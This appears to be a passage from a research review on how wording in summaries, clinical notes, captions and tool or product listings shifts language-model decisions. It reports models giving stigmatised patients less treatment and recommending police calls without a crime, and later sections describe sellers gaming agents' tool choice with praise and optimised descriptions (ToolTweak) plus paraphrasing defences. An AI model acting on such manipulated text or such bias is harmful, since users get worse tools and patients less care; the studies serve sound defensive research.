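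A more specific instruction might work better than a general request for accuracy. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), the prompt for science summaries bars the model from changing "may be associated with" to "causes". It also bars words such as "breakthrough" unless they appear in the original, so the model can repeat the source's judgements but not add its own.

Hedges have also become rarer in some published writing. *SciZoom* (2026) found that the frequency of words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in abstracts on machine learning and language processing after language models came into wide use. This is consistent with models removing hedges when they help with the writing, but the researchers' own habits could have changed over the same years.

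*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) tested how the information lost in summaries affects a second model's decisions. The researchers asked a language model to judge whether 74 long Japanese videos about health were real or fake. One of the researchers had labelled 64 of the videos fake. The model judged one of these 64 to be real when it read full transcripts, and 32 when it read another model's summaries.

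The summaries contained fewer words of certainty than the transcripts, as well as fewer tentative ones, so a more certain tone doesn't seem to explain the result. They also had about a fifth fewer emotional words for their length, and technical and institutional terms stood out more. Wake and colleagues suggest that the summaries made the fake videos look more coherent and authoritative. If so, removing emotional language did harm, because the emotional appeals were evidence about the speaker. The experiment can't separate this effect from the loss of content, since a summary leaves out claims as well as tone. The summaries also made the judging model more likely to answer "real" in general. It recognised 8 of the 10 real videos from summaries, but only 4 from full transcripts.

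### Which tone survives repeated rewriting?

Longer pipelines rewrite a message several times. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass texts along chains of 100 steps. At each step the model saw only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. In a news article about library repairs, hedged phrases such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one step, while the name of the city survived in every chain.

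Cautious texts became more assertive as they lost their hedges, but overconfident texts became milder. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and scored them from 0 to 10 for assertiveness. The scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 and were all close to 4.4 after 100 steps, so a reader could tell almost nothing from the final tone about how certain the original writer had been.

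Some emotions survived much more often than others. The researchers wrote five posts about a change of job, each expressing a different emotion, and a language model judged which emotion was dominant at the end of each chain. Anxiety remained dominant in 96% of chains, anger in 94% and joy in 89%, but hope in only 32% and disgust in 4%. The disgusted post, which condemned the old employer in moral terms, most often ended as a hopeful one. The chains also added emotion, since the angry and anxious posts kept their main emotion but gained some hope.

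The test used only one model and one post per emotion, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other texts. A hundred steps is also far more than most pipelines have, but much of the change came early, with disgust down to 16% after ten steps.

When the last instruction in the chain was to share the message with a human instead of another agent, anxiety dropped from 96% to 27% in that single step, and most of the anxious messages became hopeful. An engineer who asks the model for a readable version of what it told the next agent may therefore see a more hopeful message than the one the agent acted on.

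## What happens when a person is described with doubt, blame or suspicion?

Medical notes provide some of the best-controlled evidence on how a loaded description of a person changes a model's decision. Clinicians pass notes to each other much as a captioning model passes captions to an agent, and the next reader of a note may now be a language model. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models treat a patient when the previous clinician's note expresses doubt, blame or contempt.

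The researchers, all at Johns Hopkins University, chose four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease (an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain), obesity, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia (chronic widespread pain that no laboratory test can confirm). For each condition, clinical experts wrote one neutral note and up to 21 stigmatising replacements for the note's words and sentences, with seven in each of three categories. Some replacements cast doubt on the patient's account, some blame the patient for missed medicines or appointments, and some insult or stereotype the patient, which the study calls maligning.

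| Kind | Neutral | Stigmatising |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
| Maligning | "based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia" | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" |

Each note came in 15 versions. One was neutral, five had 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 replacements of mixed kinds, and nine had 1, 4 or 7 replacements of a single kind. The researchers made 128 copies of every version, varying the patient's name, age, gender and race. The sickle cell patients were all Black, so for them the researchers varied sexual orientation instead of race. This gave 1,920 queries per model for each condition, or 69,120 in all.

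The models then chose one of four treatments. For the sickle cell patient in the emergency department, the options were ketorolac (a non-opioid painkiller), a modest dose of either of two opioids, or a larger dose of the stronger one. The least intensive option scored 0, the two in the middle 50 and the most intensive 100. Huang and colleagues subtracted each model's score on the neutral note from its score on the stigmatising one, so the result is the change in average score, not in how often the models chose a particular treatment. A lower score means less treatment, which is not always worse.

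All nine models tended to offer less treatment when the note contained stigmatising language, although some hardly changed their decisions for certain conditions. A single stigmatising replacement lowered scores by a statistically significant amount, and more replacements lowered them further. Doubt reduced treatment the most, followed closely by blame and maligning. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their decisions the most, and GLM 5.0 the least.

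The effect was largest for fibromyalgia and smallest for sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model has fewer objective findings in fibromyalgia, so the previous clinician's doubt has more influence. We would expect this if models treat the wording as evidence. But the four scenarios also offered different treatments, and that alone could have changed the order of the conditions.

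Huang and colleagues also asked each model ten questions about its attitude to the patient, such as how much it respected him and how likely he was to exaggerate his discomfort. The answers became more negative for every model in every condition, with the largest change in Gemini 3.0 Flash and the smallest in Claude Sonnet 4.6. They conclude that stigmatising language damages a model's underlying representation of the patient even when its treatment decision stays fair, but a questionnaire can't establish that. One question, for instance, was how likely the patient was to ignore medical advice, and a note that calls him noncompliant is relevant to the answer.

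### Wording and race

Stigmatising language affected the models far more than the patient's name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation did. But Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, found such language more often in hospital notes about Black patients than in notes about white patients. A model that ignored race could therefore still offer Black patients less treatment, because their notes more often contain stigmatising language. The usual test for bias, which changes only the patient's race in a note, would not reveal this.

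How often this happens depends on how common the language is, and estimates vary widely. Himmelstein and colleagues counted only well-documented terms about diabetes, substance use and chronic pain, and found them in 2.5% of admission notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a study that put the figure between 42.8% and 59.1% for several types of note. Zhou and colleagues found such terms in AI-drafted notes too.

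### How well do the two versions match?

Huang and colleagues kept the vital signs and laboratory results identical, and they attribute any difference in treatment to the wording alone. But some of the replacements also change the facts, so the versions are not strictly matched pairs. In the table above, "sometimes" becomes "frequently". In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids for them. In the stigmatising one, he is "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently", which omits both the number and the medical reason. In one version of the obesity note, discomfort limits the movement of the patient's knee, and in the other he makes a "poor effort", a difference that would matter to a doctor deciding whether to order a scan.

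The neutral notes also tend to favour the patient. Park, Saha and colleagues (2021) read 600 real notes for *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records*. One kind of favourable language they identified was explaining a lapse from the patient's point of view, for instance that a woman had stopped checking her blood sugar because she had lost her monitor. Huang and colleagues' neutral notes repeatedly use similar language. Their cirrhosis patient misses his medicine because he has difficulty getting to the pharmacy, and their fibromyalgia patient is "understandably frustrated". The measured effect may therefore be the difference between sympathetic and hostile notes, which is presumably larger than the difference between plain and hostile ones.

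Words of doubt are harder to judge, because they may carry information. In one version the cirrhosis patient "has remained abstinent from alcohol for the past 18 months", and in the other he "claims to have" done so. His drinking matters because one of the treatment options is a referral for transplant evaluation. If the previous clinician had grounds for doubt, a reader should be less sure that he abstained. How much less depends on how clinicians use "claims" in real notes. If they use it more readily about some groups than others, it is weaker evidence than it appears.

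The neutral wording can also overstate. *Beyond Words*, a proposal for teaching medical students about the language of notes, contrasts a patient who arrives "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain". The first wording presents the pain as a fact and the second as a subjective, even suspicious, account. But a pain score is always the patient's own report. "Rates his pain 10 out of 10" keeps the source clear without hinting that he is lying, so a rewrite can remove "is insisting" without replacing it with "has".

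The steady fall in treatment as phrases accumulate also has two possible explanations. Some replacements add new claims, such as that the patient swore at a nurse, and several unfavourable claims could reasonably count for more than one. The model may also be counting repeated doubt as further evidence, although seven doubtful verbs from one annoyed clinician are closer to one opinion repeated seven times. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

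It also rests on only four patients' stories. The 128 copies changed only details such as the name and age, so they show that the result holds across demographic groups but provide little evidence about other notes.

*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* suggests that the source of the emotion matters. It compared advice from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on unruptured brain aneurysms. The researchers changed a clinician's description into the patient's own account, then added anxiety about treatment or about a rupture. Between 78% and 97% of recommendations stayed the same, depending on the model and the change. Anxiety moved the advice away from the expert team's decision in 18 cases and towards it in 10. Unlike "claims" and "noncompliant", which indicate how far a colleague trusts the patient, the patient's own fear contains no accusation against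 him.

### Longer reasoning and rewritten notes

Huang and colleagues ran their main experiment with the models' reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. They then tried two remedies, both only on the model most affected for each condition: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Llama for fibromyalgia.

Setting the reasoning effort to high or maximum reduced the effect, but treatment scores still fell as stigmatising phrases accumulated. At the highest phrase counts, much of the benefit disappeared, and in the cirrhosis scenario almost all of it did. The other remedy had the model rewrite the note in neutral language, then decide from the rewritten version. The prompt defined doubt, blame and maligning, and required the model to preserve every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. This helped less than longer reasoning, and neither remedy improved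 the attitude scores much.

Huang and colleagues infer that models are poor at recognising stigmatising language even though it influences them. That may be right, but missing information could also explain the result. A model given only "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" cannot restore the detail that the patient has 8 to 10 crises a year, and the prompt forbids it to guess. Even a perfect rewrite would be polite but contain less information than the original neutral note. To test this, a clinical expert could rewrite the same notes under the same rules. If models given the expert's versions still offered less treatment, missing facts would be the likelier cause.

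The same model rewrote the text and made the decisions. Huang and colleagues did not test a separate model as a filter because, they argue, adding one would be largely impractical for hospitals. Many agent systems already pass text between different models, so it would be easy enough to try a stronger model for the rewriting in those systems.

### Do models copy a human bias or exceed it?

The sickle cell note comes from an experiment on people. In *Do Words Matter?*, Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) to read one of two notes about the same invented patient. On an attitude scale from 7 to 35, readers of the neutral note averaged 25.6 and readers of the stigmatising note averaged 20.6.

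The residents also chose the patient's pain treatment. According to HCPLive's *Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records Affects Future Treatment* (2018), they picked a dose after the first part of the note and could adjust the plan after an update. The two decisions together, according to the article, gave a score from 2 to 7. Goddu and colleagues report average scores of 6.22 for the neutral note and 5.56 for the stigmatising one, a gap of about 13% of the scale. HCPLive gives lower averages, 5.3 and 4.7, with nearly the same gap.

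Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018) reports that even the trainees who identified the language as stigmatising tended to think worse of the patient and treat his pain less aggressively. An instruction to watch for loaded wording may therefore not be enough for human readers either.

Huang and colleagues write that models "inherit and exacerbate" human bias. The effect has the same direction in both experiments, but comparing them can't show that it is larger in models, because the 2026 study had no human participants and its 0-to-100 score for one choice isn't comparable with the residents' 2-to-7 score for two. Testing that would require giving models and doctors the same notes and the same options. The evidence doesn't establish "inherit" either, because the score would fall whether a model had learned a prejudice from medical text or was treating a colleague's doubt as information.

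The models may also have seen the earlier experiment. Huang and colleagues reused several of its sentences, including one in which the patient's girlfriend lies on the bed with her shoes on and asks for a bus token. Johns Hopkins Medicine had published that sentence online beside its neutral counterpart. Recognition probably didn't inflate the overall result, because their prompts didn't name the experiment, unlike those behind Bose's largest effects, and treatment changed least in the sickle cell scenario. But it could have made some models more careful about that patient.

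### Judging strangers on camera

Researchers have tested real models on a task like that of the invented agent at the front door. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) showed frames from 928 Ring videos to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, all long since replaced. In separate prompts, each repeated three times per video, they asked each model whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police.

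Human annotators saw a theft or a break-in in 39.4% of the videos. The share of answers stating that a crime was happening was 0% for Gemini, 0.5% for GPT-4 and 12.3% for Claude. Yet Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police about 45% of the time and GPT-4 about 20%. For videos in which the annotators saw no crime, the rates were 38.5% for Gemini, 43.0% for Claude and 11.9% for GPT-4. GPT-4's rates for the police question exclude its refusals, which made up 2,246 of 2,784 responses.

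A model can consistently deny that a crime is happening and still recommend calling the police, since a resident might sensibly report someone who is trying car doors. But one of the examples is hard to defend. The annotators saw a person waiting at an entrance for a response. When asked about crime, GPT-4 answered no and described the person as "simply standing near the door". When asked about the police, it answered yes and described the same person as "suspiciously lingering around the entrance".

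The prompt required GPT-4 to answer yes or no before giving its reason, so the word "suspiciously" can't have caused that decision. In a longer pipeline, though, it could easily cause the next decision. If the system logged the reason and a second agent read the log, that agent would receive GPT-4's justification as a description of the visitor.

The results on race are mixed. No model recommended calling the police more often for people with darker skin. After Jain and colleagues controlled for the activity, the time of day and several features of the neighbourhood, GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police less often in neighbourhoods with a higher share of white residents. But when they compared majority-white neighbourhoods with others without these controls, no model showed a significant difference in how often it recommended calling the police for videos without a crime.

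Newer models still judge strangers on little evidence. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed eight vision-language models 1,505 photographs of faces and asked questions about hiring, law and healthcare. The legal questions included whether the person posed a security threat and whether they looked more like a criminal or a law-abiding civilian. The correct answer to nearly all of these was "cannot tell", because a face doesn't provide enough information to answer them.

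GPT-5.2 with reasoning answered 86.4% of the legal questions correctly and Llama 3.2 Vision 7.0%, with an average of 60.0% across the eight models. Qwen3-VL scored 45.7%, well below the older Qwen2.5-VL at 82.8%. A low score doesn't mean that a model is suspicious of people, because "No, this person is not a threat" also counts as wrong, and a model that trusted everyone could get most of the questions wrong.

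In both studies the models saw the images directly. The results suggest what a captioning model might write about a stranger, but they don't show how an agent would respond to the caption.

### Robots and the names of groups

In Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, the description of the person does arrive as text. The researchers followed SayCan, a method of robot planning in which a language model scores each available action by how probable its text is as a continuation of the prompt:

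> chosen action = the action *a* with the highest P(text of *a* | prompt)

The researchers inserted dozens of descriptions of people into each of several prompts and recorded the probability of the most negative option. In one prompt, they asked whether an office-cleaning robot should expect the described person's room to be clean, acceptable or dirty. In others, they asked how far a robot should stand from the person, how much to trust them, what security risk they posed or how urgently to rescue them.

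The list included "Romani" and "Gypsy", which are close to a matched pair because they name the same group, though many Romani people consider "Gypsy" a slur. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of at least 0.8 that a "Gypsy" person's room would be dirty, but near zero for a "Romani" person's room. Changing only the name therefore raised the robot's estimate by around 80 percentage points or more.

A more respectful name did not always help. When the prompt concerned security, Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave a probability of at least 0.5 that the person was high risk under either name. It gave at least 0.7 for people described as Palestinian, Muslim or Middle-Eastern. A filter for evaluative words would miss these three words because none is an insult, so some of the harm comes from ordinary identity words that are irrelevant to the task.

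These numbers probably overstate what would happen in a working robot. The descriptor was the only information about the person in the prompt, so the models had nothing else to base an answer on, whereas a real cleaning robot could look at the floor. Both models are also old, and no robot acted on the output.

### From single models to pipelines

The medical and robot experiments show that a single model changes its choice when people describe someone differently. In a full pipeline, another model writes the description, as in Mokhtari and colleagues' system for reviewing violent video. Their results show how much a decision can depend on particular pieces of text. The deciding model listed the observations behind each answer, and when the researchers hid those observations, 49% of the decisions changed, compared with 0.6% when they hid observations at random.

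Working from text barely lowered the system's score. It scored 0.967 on F1, a measure that combines missed clips and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, while a single model that watched and heard the clips scored 0.968. But most of the clips the researchers checked by hand were clear-cut. A word such as "menacing" would be most able to change the decision on an ambiguous clip, like one of people exchanging threatening stares, about which two human annotators independently answered "unsure". Mokhtari and colleagues removed observations without rewording them, so their test doesn't measure the effect of word choice.

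A written record of police video can shift blame without any evaluative words, for example by naming a member of the public as the speaker of an officer's threat. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested pipelines that turn police body-camera recordings into a list of events and a transcript. GPT-5 uses a first model's descriptions to classify each event and identify who acted and who was acted on. On 27 published British recordings, the pipeline that scored best on most measures reported events that the footage didn't support in 13.6% of cases and assigned 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. The study didn't test what a later reader would decide from these records.

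Huang and colleagues' rewriting remedy comes closer to a complete chain, because a model wrote a description of a person and a model then chose a treatment based on it. But the chain began with a hostile note written by a human, so the result concerns how much of that human's judgement remains after a model rewrites the note. To measure the effect of evaluative words that a captioning model adds itself, researchers could take a system like Mokhtari and colleagues', keep its stored observations, and change only the words that describe people.

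## What happens when a tool or product is described with praise?

Researchers can isolate the effect of evaluative words more easily in a listing for a tool or product than in a description of a person. They add a sentence of praise, leave the rest unchanged, and count how often an agent picks the item. Unlike a captioning model, which gains nothing by writing "suspiciously", a company that calls its own tool "world-class" may earn money each time an agent uses it.

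Many agents reach their tools, such as a weather service or an email sender, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside software. The agent sees each tool's name, plain-language description and list of accepted inputs, but not its code. The provider usually writes all three, and a public tool registry may publish them. The description therefore works like an intermediate output, except that a seller often writes it.

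Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, took test questions that needed one tool, added a copy of that tool, and edited only the copy's description. In one edit, they added a sentence saying the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose" and "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the ratio was 7.8 to 1.

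That sentence combines praise with an instruction, and Faghih and colleagues also tested each part alone. The praise gave ratios of 4.4 for GPT-4.1 and 3.2 for Qwen, and the instruction gave 3.0 and 2.0. Praise therefore accounts for part of the sevenfold effect. The effects of other additions varied more between models. Naming a well-known company or person raised GPT-4.1's use of a tool by 9% to 44% but barely affected Qwen's.

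The order of the tools also mattered. When both copies had the same description, GPT-4.1 used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders. However, the copies' names ended in 1 and 2. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) found in *ToolTweak* that such a suffix can drastically change which of two identical tools a model picks, so the names may explain some of the apparent order effect.

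### The same tool with and without praise

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, separated praise from instructions and from facts. For the two main studies, Wang fixed the hypotheses, listings and analysis before collecting any data, and recorded them in the project's own repository rather than with an outside registry.

In each trial, one of two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini, received a request and two tool listings and had to call exactly one tool. Both listings contained the same plain description of what the tool does, and one could also contain praise or a checkable specification. Neutral filler kept the lengths similar in the main comparison, and every trial ran with the listings in both orders. A script confirmed that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities. The table shows how many percentage points each addition added to the share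 of trials in which the model picked that tool.

| Addition | Example | Nano | Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
| Authority | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
| Promised outcome | "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | | +44 | +43 |
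| Checkable specification | "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" | +28 | +40 |

When all four kinds were used together, nano's share rose from 53% to 96% and mini's from 47% to 90%. After Wang corrected for the number of tests, promised outcomes had no clear effect on either model, and authority had no clear effect on nano.

The specification did no better than a single superlative, and Wang concludes that agents give checkable claims no extra weight. That may go too far, because a user who wants the weather for the next two days doesn't need to know the grid resolution. The models did respond to facts relevant to the request in a separate check, where one listing stated the capability the task needed and the other stated a worse one. This raised the better tool's share by 43 points in nano and 50 in mini, about as much as all four kinds of praise.

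List order had a larger effect than any of these additions. When the listings were identical, both models picked the first tool about 86% of the time and the second about 14%, a gap of about 72 points. An earlier exploratory study by Wang covered more models and found that the direction of this effect varies by model. Given two neutral listings, DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI models picked the first in at least 80% of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 21%. Praise could sometimes overcome order. Nano picked a fully praised tool in second place 98% of the time, compared with 76% for a plain tool in first place. For mini, the shares were 82% and 86%.

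### When the praised tool cannot do the job

If two tools are equally good, picking the praised one doesn't harm the user, so Wang also added the praise to the descriptions of tools that could not do what the user had asked.

The effect of praise depended on the kind of limit the tool had. When the tool had a numeric limit that was too small for the task, all four kinds of praise raised how often nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and how often mini did from 0% to 21%. When the tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever chose it, with or without praise. For example, both always rejected a US-only forecasting tool when the user asked about Nairobi.

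The numeric failures were concentrated in certain tasks:

| The task needs | Limits of the two tools | Nano picks the weaker tool, without praise | With praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| a 300 MB file | 5 MB and 2 GB | 50% | 80% |
| 15 sources | 5 and 20 results | 8% | 68% |
| a 5-minute run | 10 seconds and 30 minutes | 8% | 50% |
| 40 attendees | 5 and 100 attendees | 5% | 35% |
| 120 recipients | 3 and 500 recipients | 0% | 20% |
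| 250,000 rows | 1,000 and 10 million rows | 3% | 13% |

The 300 MB file is 60 times too large for the first tool, which has a 5 MB limit, but fits easily within the second tool's limit of 2 GB (about 2,000 MB). Yet nano picked the first tool half the time without any praise, no better than chance, and in 80% of trials with praise. It may have ignored the units and taken 5 to be a higher limit than 2, or it may have favored the first tool because its limit was in MB, like the file size in the request. The experiment doesn't show whether nano made either mistake, because Wang planned a test of reasoning traces but did not run it.

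Mini, the larger model, did not have this problem. In a later study of listing formats, it picked the 2 GB tool in every trial with ordinary prose listings, even when only the other tool was praised. Nano picked the 5 MB tool in 72% of trials with the same wording in that study, rather than the earlier 80%, so the figures for single tasks are only approximate. On the web search task, however, praise raised mini's choice of the weaker tool from 0% to 43%.

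Wang calls the main results provisional because ratings from two people, who did not know the results and were to judge whether any of the praise made a checkable claim, were not ready. Keeping every phrase led to the same verdicts, however. The division into numeric and coverage limits is weaker evidence than the overall effect of praise, because Wang made it after seeing the data. The planned test combined both kinds of limit and met its criterion for mini but not for nano.

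Wang had also held back three applications until the analysis was final. On these, the four kinds of praise together added 35 points in nano and 31 in mini, but no single kind had a significant effect. Those tests were too small to reliably detect effects below about 16 to 26 points. Both models are small, mini's praise tests covered only three of the eleven main applications, and every choice was between two tools. A larger model choosing from a long list, or free to call no tool, might behave differently.

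### Praise for products

Shopping experiments cover more models, though the text they add is less purely evaluative. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products on a mock shopping site. The researchers added a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" below one product's title. When the two products had the same rating and price, the added sentences increased how often models chose that product by up to 62 percentage points on average, with the largest increase in GPT-4o.

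The fairer comparison between people and GPT-4o uses products that also differed in rating and price. Under those conditions, the added sentences shifted people's choices by 9.9 points and GPT-4o's by 31 points. Some of the sentences also gave good reasons to buy. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a real saving, and the most effective sentence described the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site.

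Comparing equal products can show that praise breaks a tie, but not how large a disadvantage it can outweigh. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this by raising the price of the promoted product until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a price increase of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 item. "A popular choice" offset 0.7%. A product labelled "Only a few left in stock" won 95% of choices at equal prices, but a 1.6% price increase cancelled that advantage.

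A 44-point effect between identical tools could therefore reflect a preference that a small real difference would outweigh. The figures also vary between models. The best-seller claim was worth only 1.8% for Claude Sonnet, but Buecheler and colleagues caution that a model that is very sensitive to price can have a low figure even if the claim makes it more likely to choose the product.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had a language model act for a seller and rewrite one product's description to attract AI buyers. They gave it data on how often the buying model chose each of eight competing products and told it not to invent features. The product's share of simulated purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

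The effect varied widely around these averages. The rewrite made no significant difference in three quarters of the combinations of product and buying model, but it added 23.6 points for a phone cover when Gemini was the buyer. The gain doesn't necessarily come from praise, because a rewrite can also make a product's real features more prominent.

### Why does the wrong coverage settle the choice?

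One possible reason is that praise has a limited effect, and a disqualifying fault outweighs it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, 2026) argue that strong models can override a bias when one option is much better, so a test needs options of nearly equal quality to expose it. In their shopping test, the promoted product meets every requirement except one, such as the preferred brand. They report that agents often chose the inferior option in tests on shopping, recruitment and paper review, even when the models could identify the better one.

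A wrong brand is a categorical fault, but it doesn't make the product useless. A fault may therefore protect an agent because it rules an option out, not because it is categorical. The test also covered more than praise, since some of the additions were false facts, such as an invented famous brand, or gave a real incentive, such as 90% off.

The size of the fault can't explain all of Wang's results. A limit of three recipients rules out one message to 120 people just as firmly as coverage of the United States rules out Nairobi. The results may differ because some faults are easier for a model to detect. The Nairobi request fits "worldwide" but not "United States only", so the model doesn't have to calculate anything. According to *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026), an earlier study, BiasBusters, found that a match in meaning between the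 request and a tool's listing strongly affects which tool the model chooses. Such matching helps little with the numbers 120, 3 and 500, because the model has to identify them as a requirement and two limits and then compare them.

An obvious mismatch can decide which tool a model picks. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, asked five recent models to send an email with a copy to a second person. Only one of the tools had an input field for the second address, and all five models picked it, even when it came second in the list. A model has to fill in a tool's fields to call it, so it can hardly overlook a missing one, but it can call a tool without considering a size limit at the end of the description. The experiment tested the missing field against list order, not against praise.

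The names of a tool's input fields can also affect how often models choose it when every tool is suitable. When Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's "to" field to "recipient_id", the rate at which models chose that tool fell to between 1% and 10%. With "receiver", it stayed between 35% and 51%. The models may have taken "recipient_id" to mean an account number rather than an email address. A filter that removes praise would not prevent this effect, because none of these names is evaluative.

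In Wang's data, praise seems to have less effect when the listing contains a relevant limit. Between equal tools, all four kinds of praise multiplied nano's odds of picking the praised tool by about 23. With numeric limits, nano picked the capable tool in 84% of trials without praise and 49% with it. Its odds went from about 5 to 1 in favour of the capable tool to about even, a factor of between 5 and 6. This comparison is rough and pools tasks with very different failure rates. With coverage limits, nano picked the capable tool in every trial, so the factor cannot be calculated. Praise may have had no effect there, or one too small to detect.

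In the exploratory study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked a praised tool with the wrong coverage in 18% of trials, while the other three models never did. Claude's preference for the second tool in the list may explain some of these choices.

Stating the deciding requirement in the request also seems to help. Wang tested praise on tools that demanded the user's location and contacts, even though the user had said the task needed no personal data. Praise raised the rate at which nano chose these tools by about 3 points and did not raise it for mini. Cherep and colleagues found something similar with user preferences. Expert recommendations lost nearly all their effect when the model was told that the user distrusted them, but the model followed them almost every time when told that the user valued them highly.

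### Fields, labels and warnings

Wang also tested changes to the listings themselves. In one format, each listing had labelled fields for the tool's function and its limit, and any praise went into a separate field called "Provider description". The table gives the share of trials in which nano picked the capable tool when the limits were numeric and any praise was in the weaker tool's listing.

| Format | No praise | Praise |
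|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 84% | 49% |
| Labelled fields | 88% | 75% |

Fields helped mainly by reducing the effect of praise. Removing the praise from ordinary prose brought nano back to 84%, and fields added only 4 points to that. If a registry can't remove the praise, though, fields recover 26 points. For mini, switching to fields but keeping the praise made no clear difference (87%, compared with 89% in prose), but removing the praise as well raised its share to 100%. For the 300 MB file, nano picked the right tool in 28% of trials with prose and praise, 60% with fields and praise, and 70% with fields and no praise, which was the best format.

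Wang suggests that stating limits in the units users use in their requests might help with the remaining errors, but nobody has tested this in a registry. Fields also depend on providers filling them in honestly, since a provider could enter a false limit as easily as a boast.

Labels had mixed effects. In the exploratory study, a "Sponsored" label made four models choose the promoted tool less often, by 26 to 34 percentage points, and lowered DeepSeek-V3's rate by 3 points. Four of the five models still chose the promoted tool more than half the time. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose it in only about 34% of trials, less often than chance. A sponsored tool can still be the better one, so a label can replace a bias toward promoted tools with a bias against them.

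Allouah and colleagues found smaller effects for products. A "Sponsored" tag lowered a product's share from 10% to about 8% or 9%. An "Overall Pick" tag, which the platform assigns, not the seller, raised it from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A registry that removed sellers' praise but added its own badges could therefore steer agents more strongly than the praise did.

Warnings had little effect on the models' choices. When Wang told the models in their instructions that some tools came from commercial partners, only Claude's choices changed, by 12 points. The warning may have been too vague to act on, because it didn't identify the partners or tell the models which words to discount. A more specific instruction can also fail. When Allouah and colleagues told shopping agents to ignore a product's position on the page, the position effects largely remained.

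Providers also have little reason to stop using praise on their own, as Wang shows with a simple model of two providers offering identical tools. If both use praise, each gets half the traffic. If one stops, its share drops from 50% to about 4%, a loss of about 92% of its traffic. Using praise is therefore worthwhile unless it costs more than the lost traffic is worth. Yet both providers would be better off if neither paid for it, because each would still get half the traffic.

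### Paraphrasing the descriptions

A registry or an agent could also rewrite every description in neutral language before the agent chooses. Sneh and colleagues tested this defence against two kinds of promotion, with five tools competing for each request, so an average tool gets about 20% of the choices. In the first, they added a fixed set of sentences similar to those Faghih and colleagues used. In the second, which they call ToolTweak, a language model repeatedly rewrote a tool's name and description, checked how often the agent picked the tool, and kept the best version. The agent's own model then paraphrased all the descriptions in an objective style. The table gives the promoted tool's share of choices before and after paraphrasing.

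| Model | Fixed sentences | Optimised wording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 69% → 30% | 82% → 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 56% → 21% | 49% → 30% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% → 38% | 74% → 63% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 89% → 23% | 51% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% → 20% | 34% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% → 33% | 46% → 34% |

Paraphrasing the tool descriptions removed most of the advantage gained from the fixed sentences, but less of the advantage gained from the optimised wording. The attacking model's instructions encouraged it to put the bias into factual claims, which a faithful paraphrase would keep. The defence also left tool names unchanged, including promotional ones such as "BestWeather". When the attacker optimised its wording against agents that paraphrased, the promoted tool's share rose again, to 60% in DeepSeek and 68% in gpt-oss-20B.

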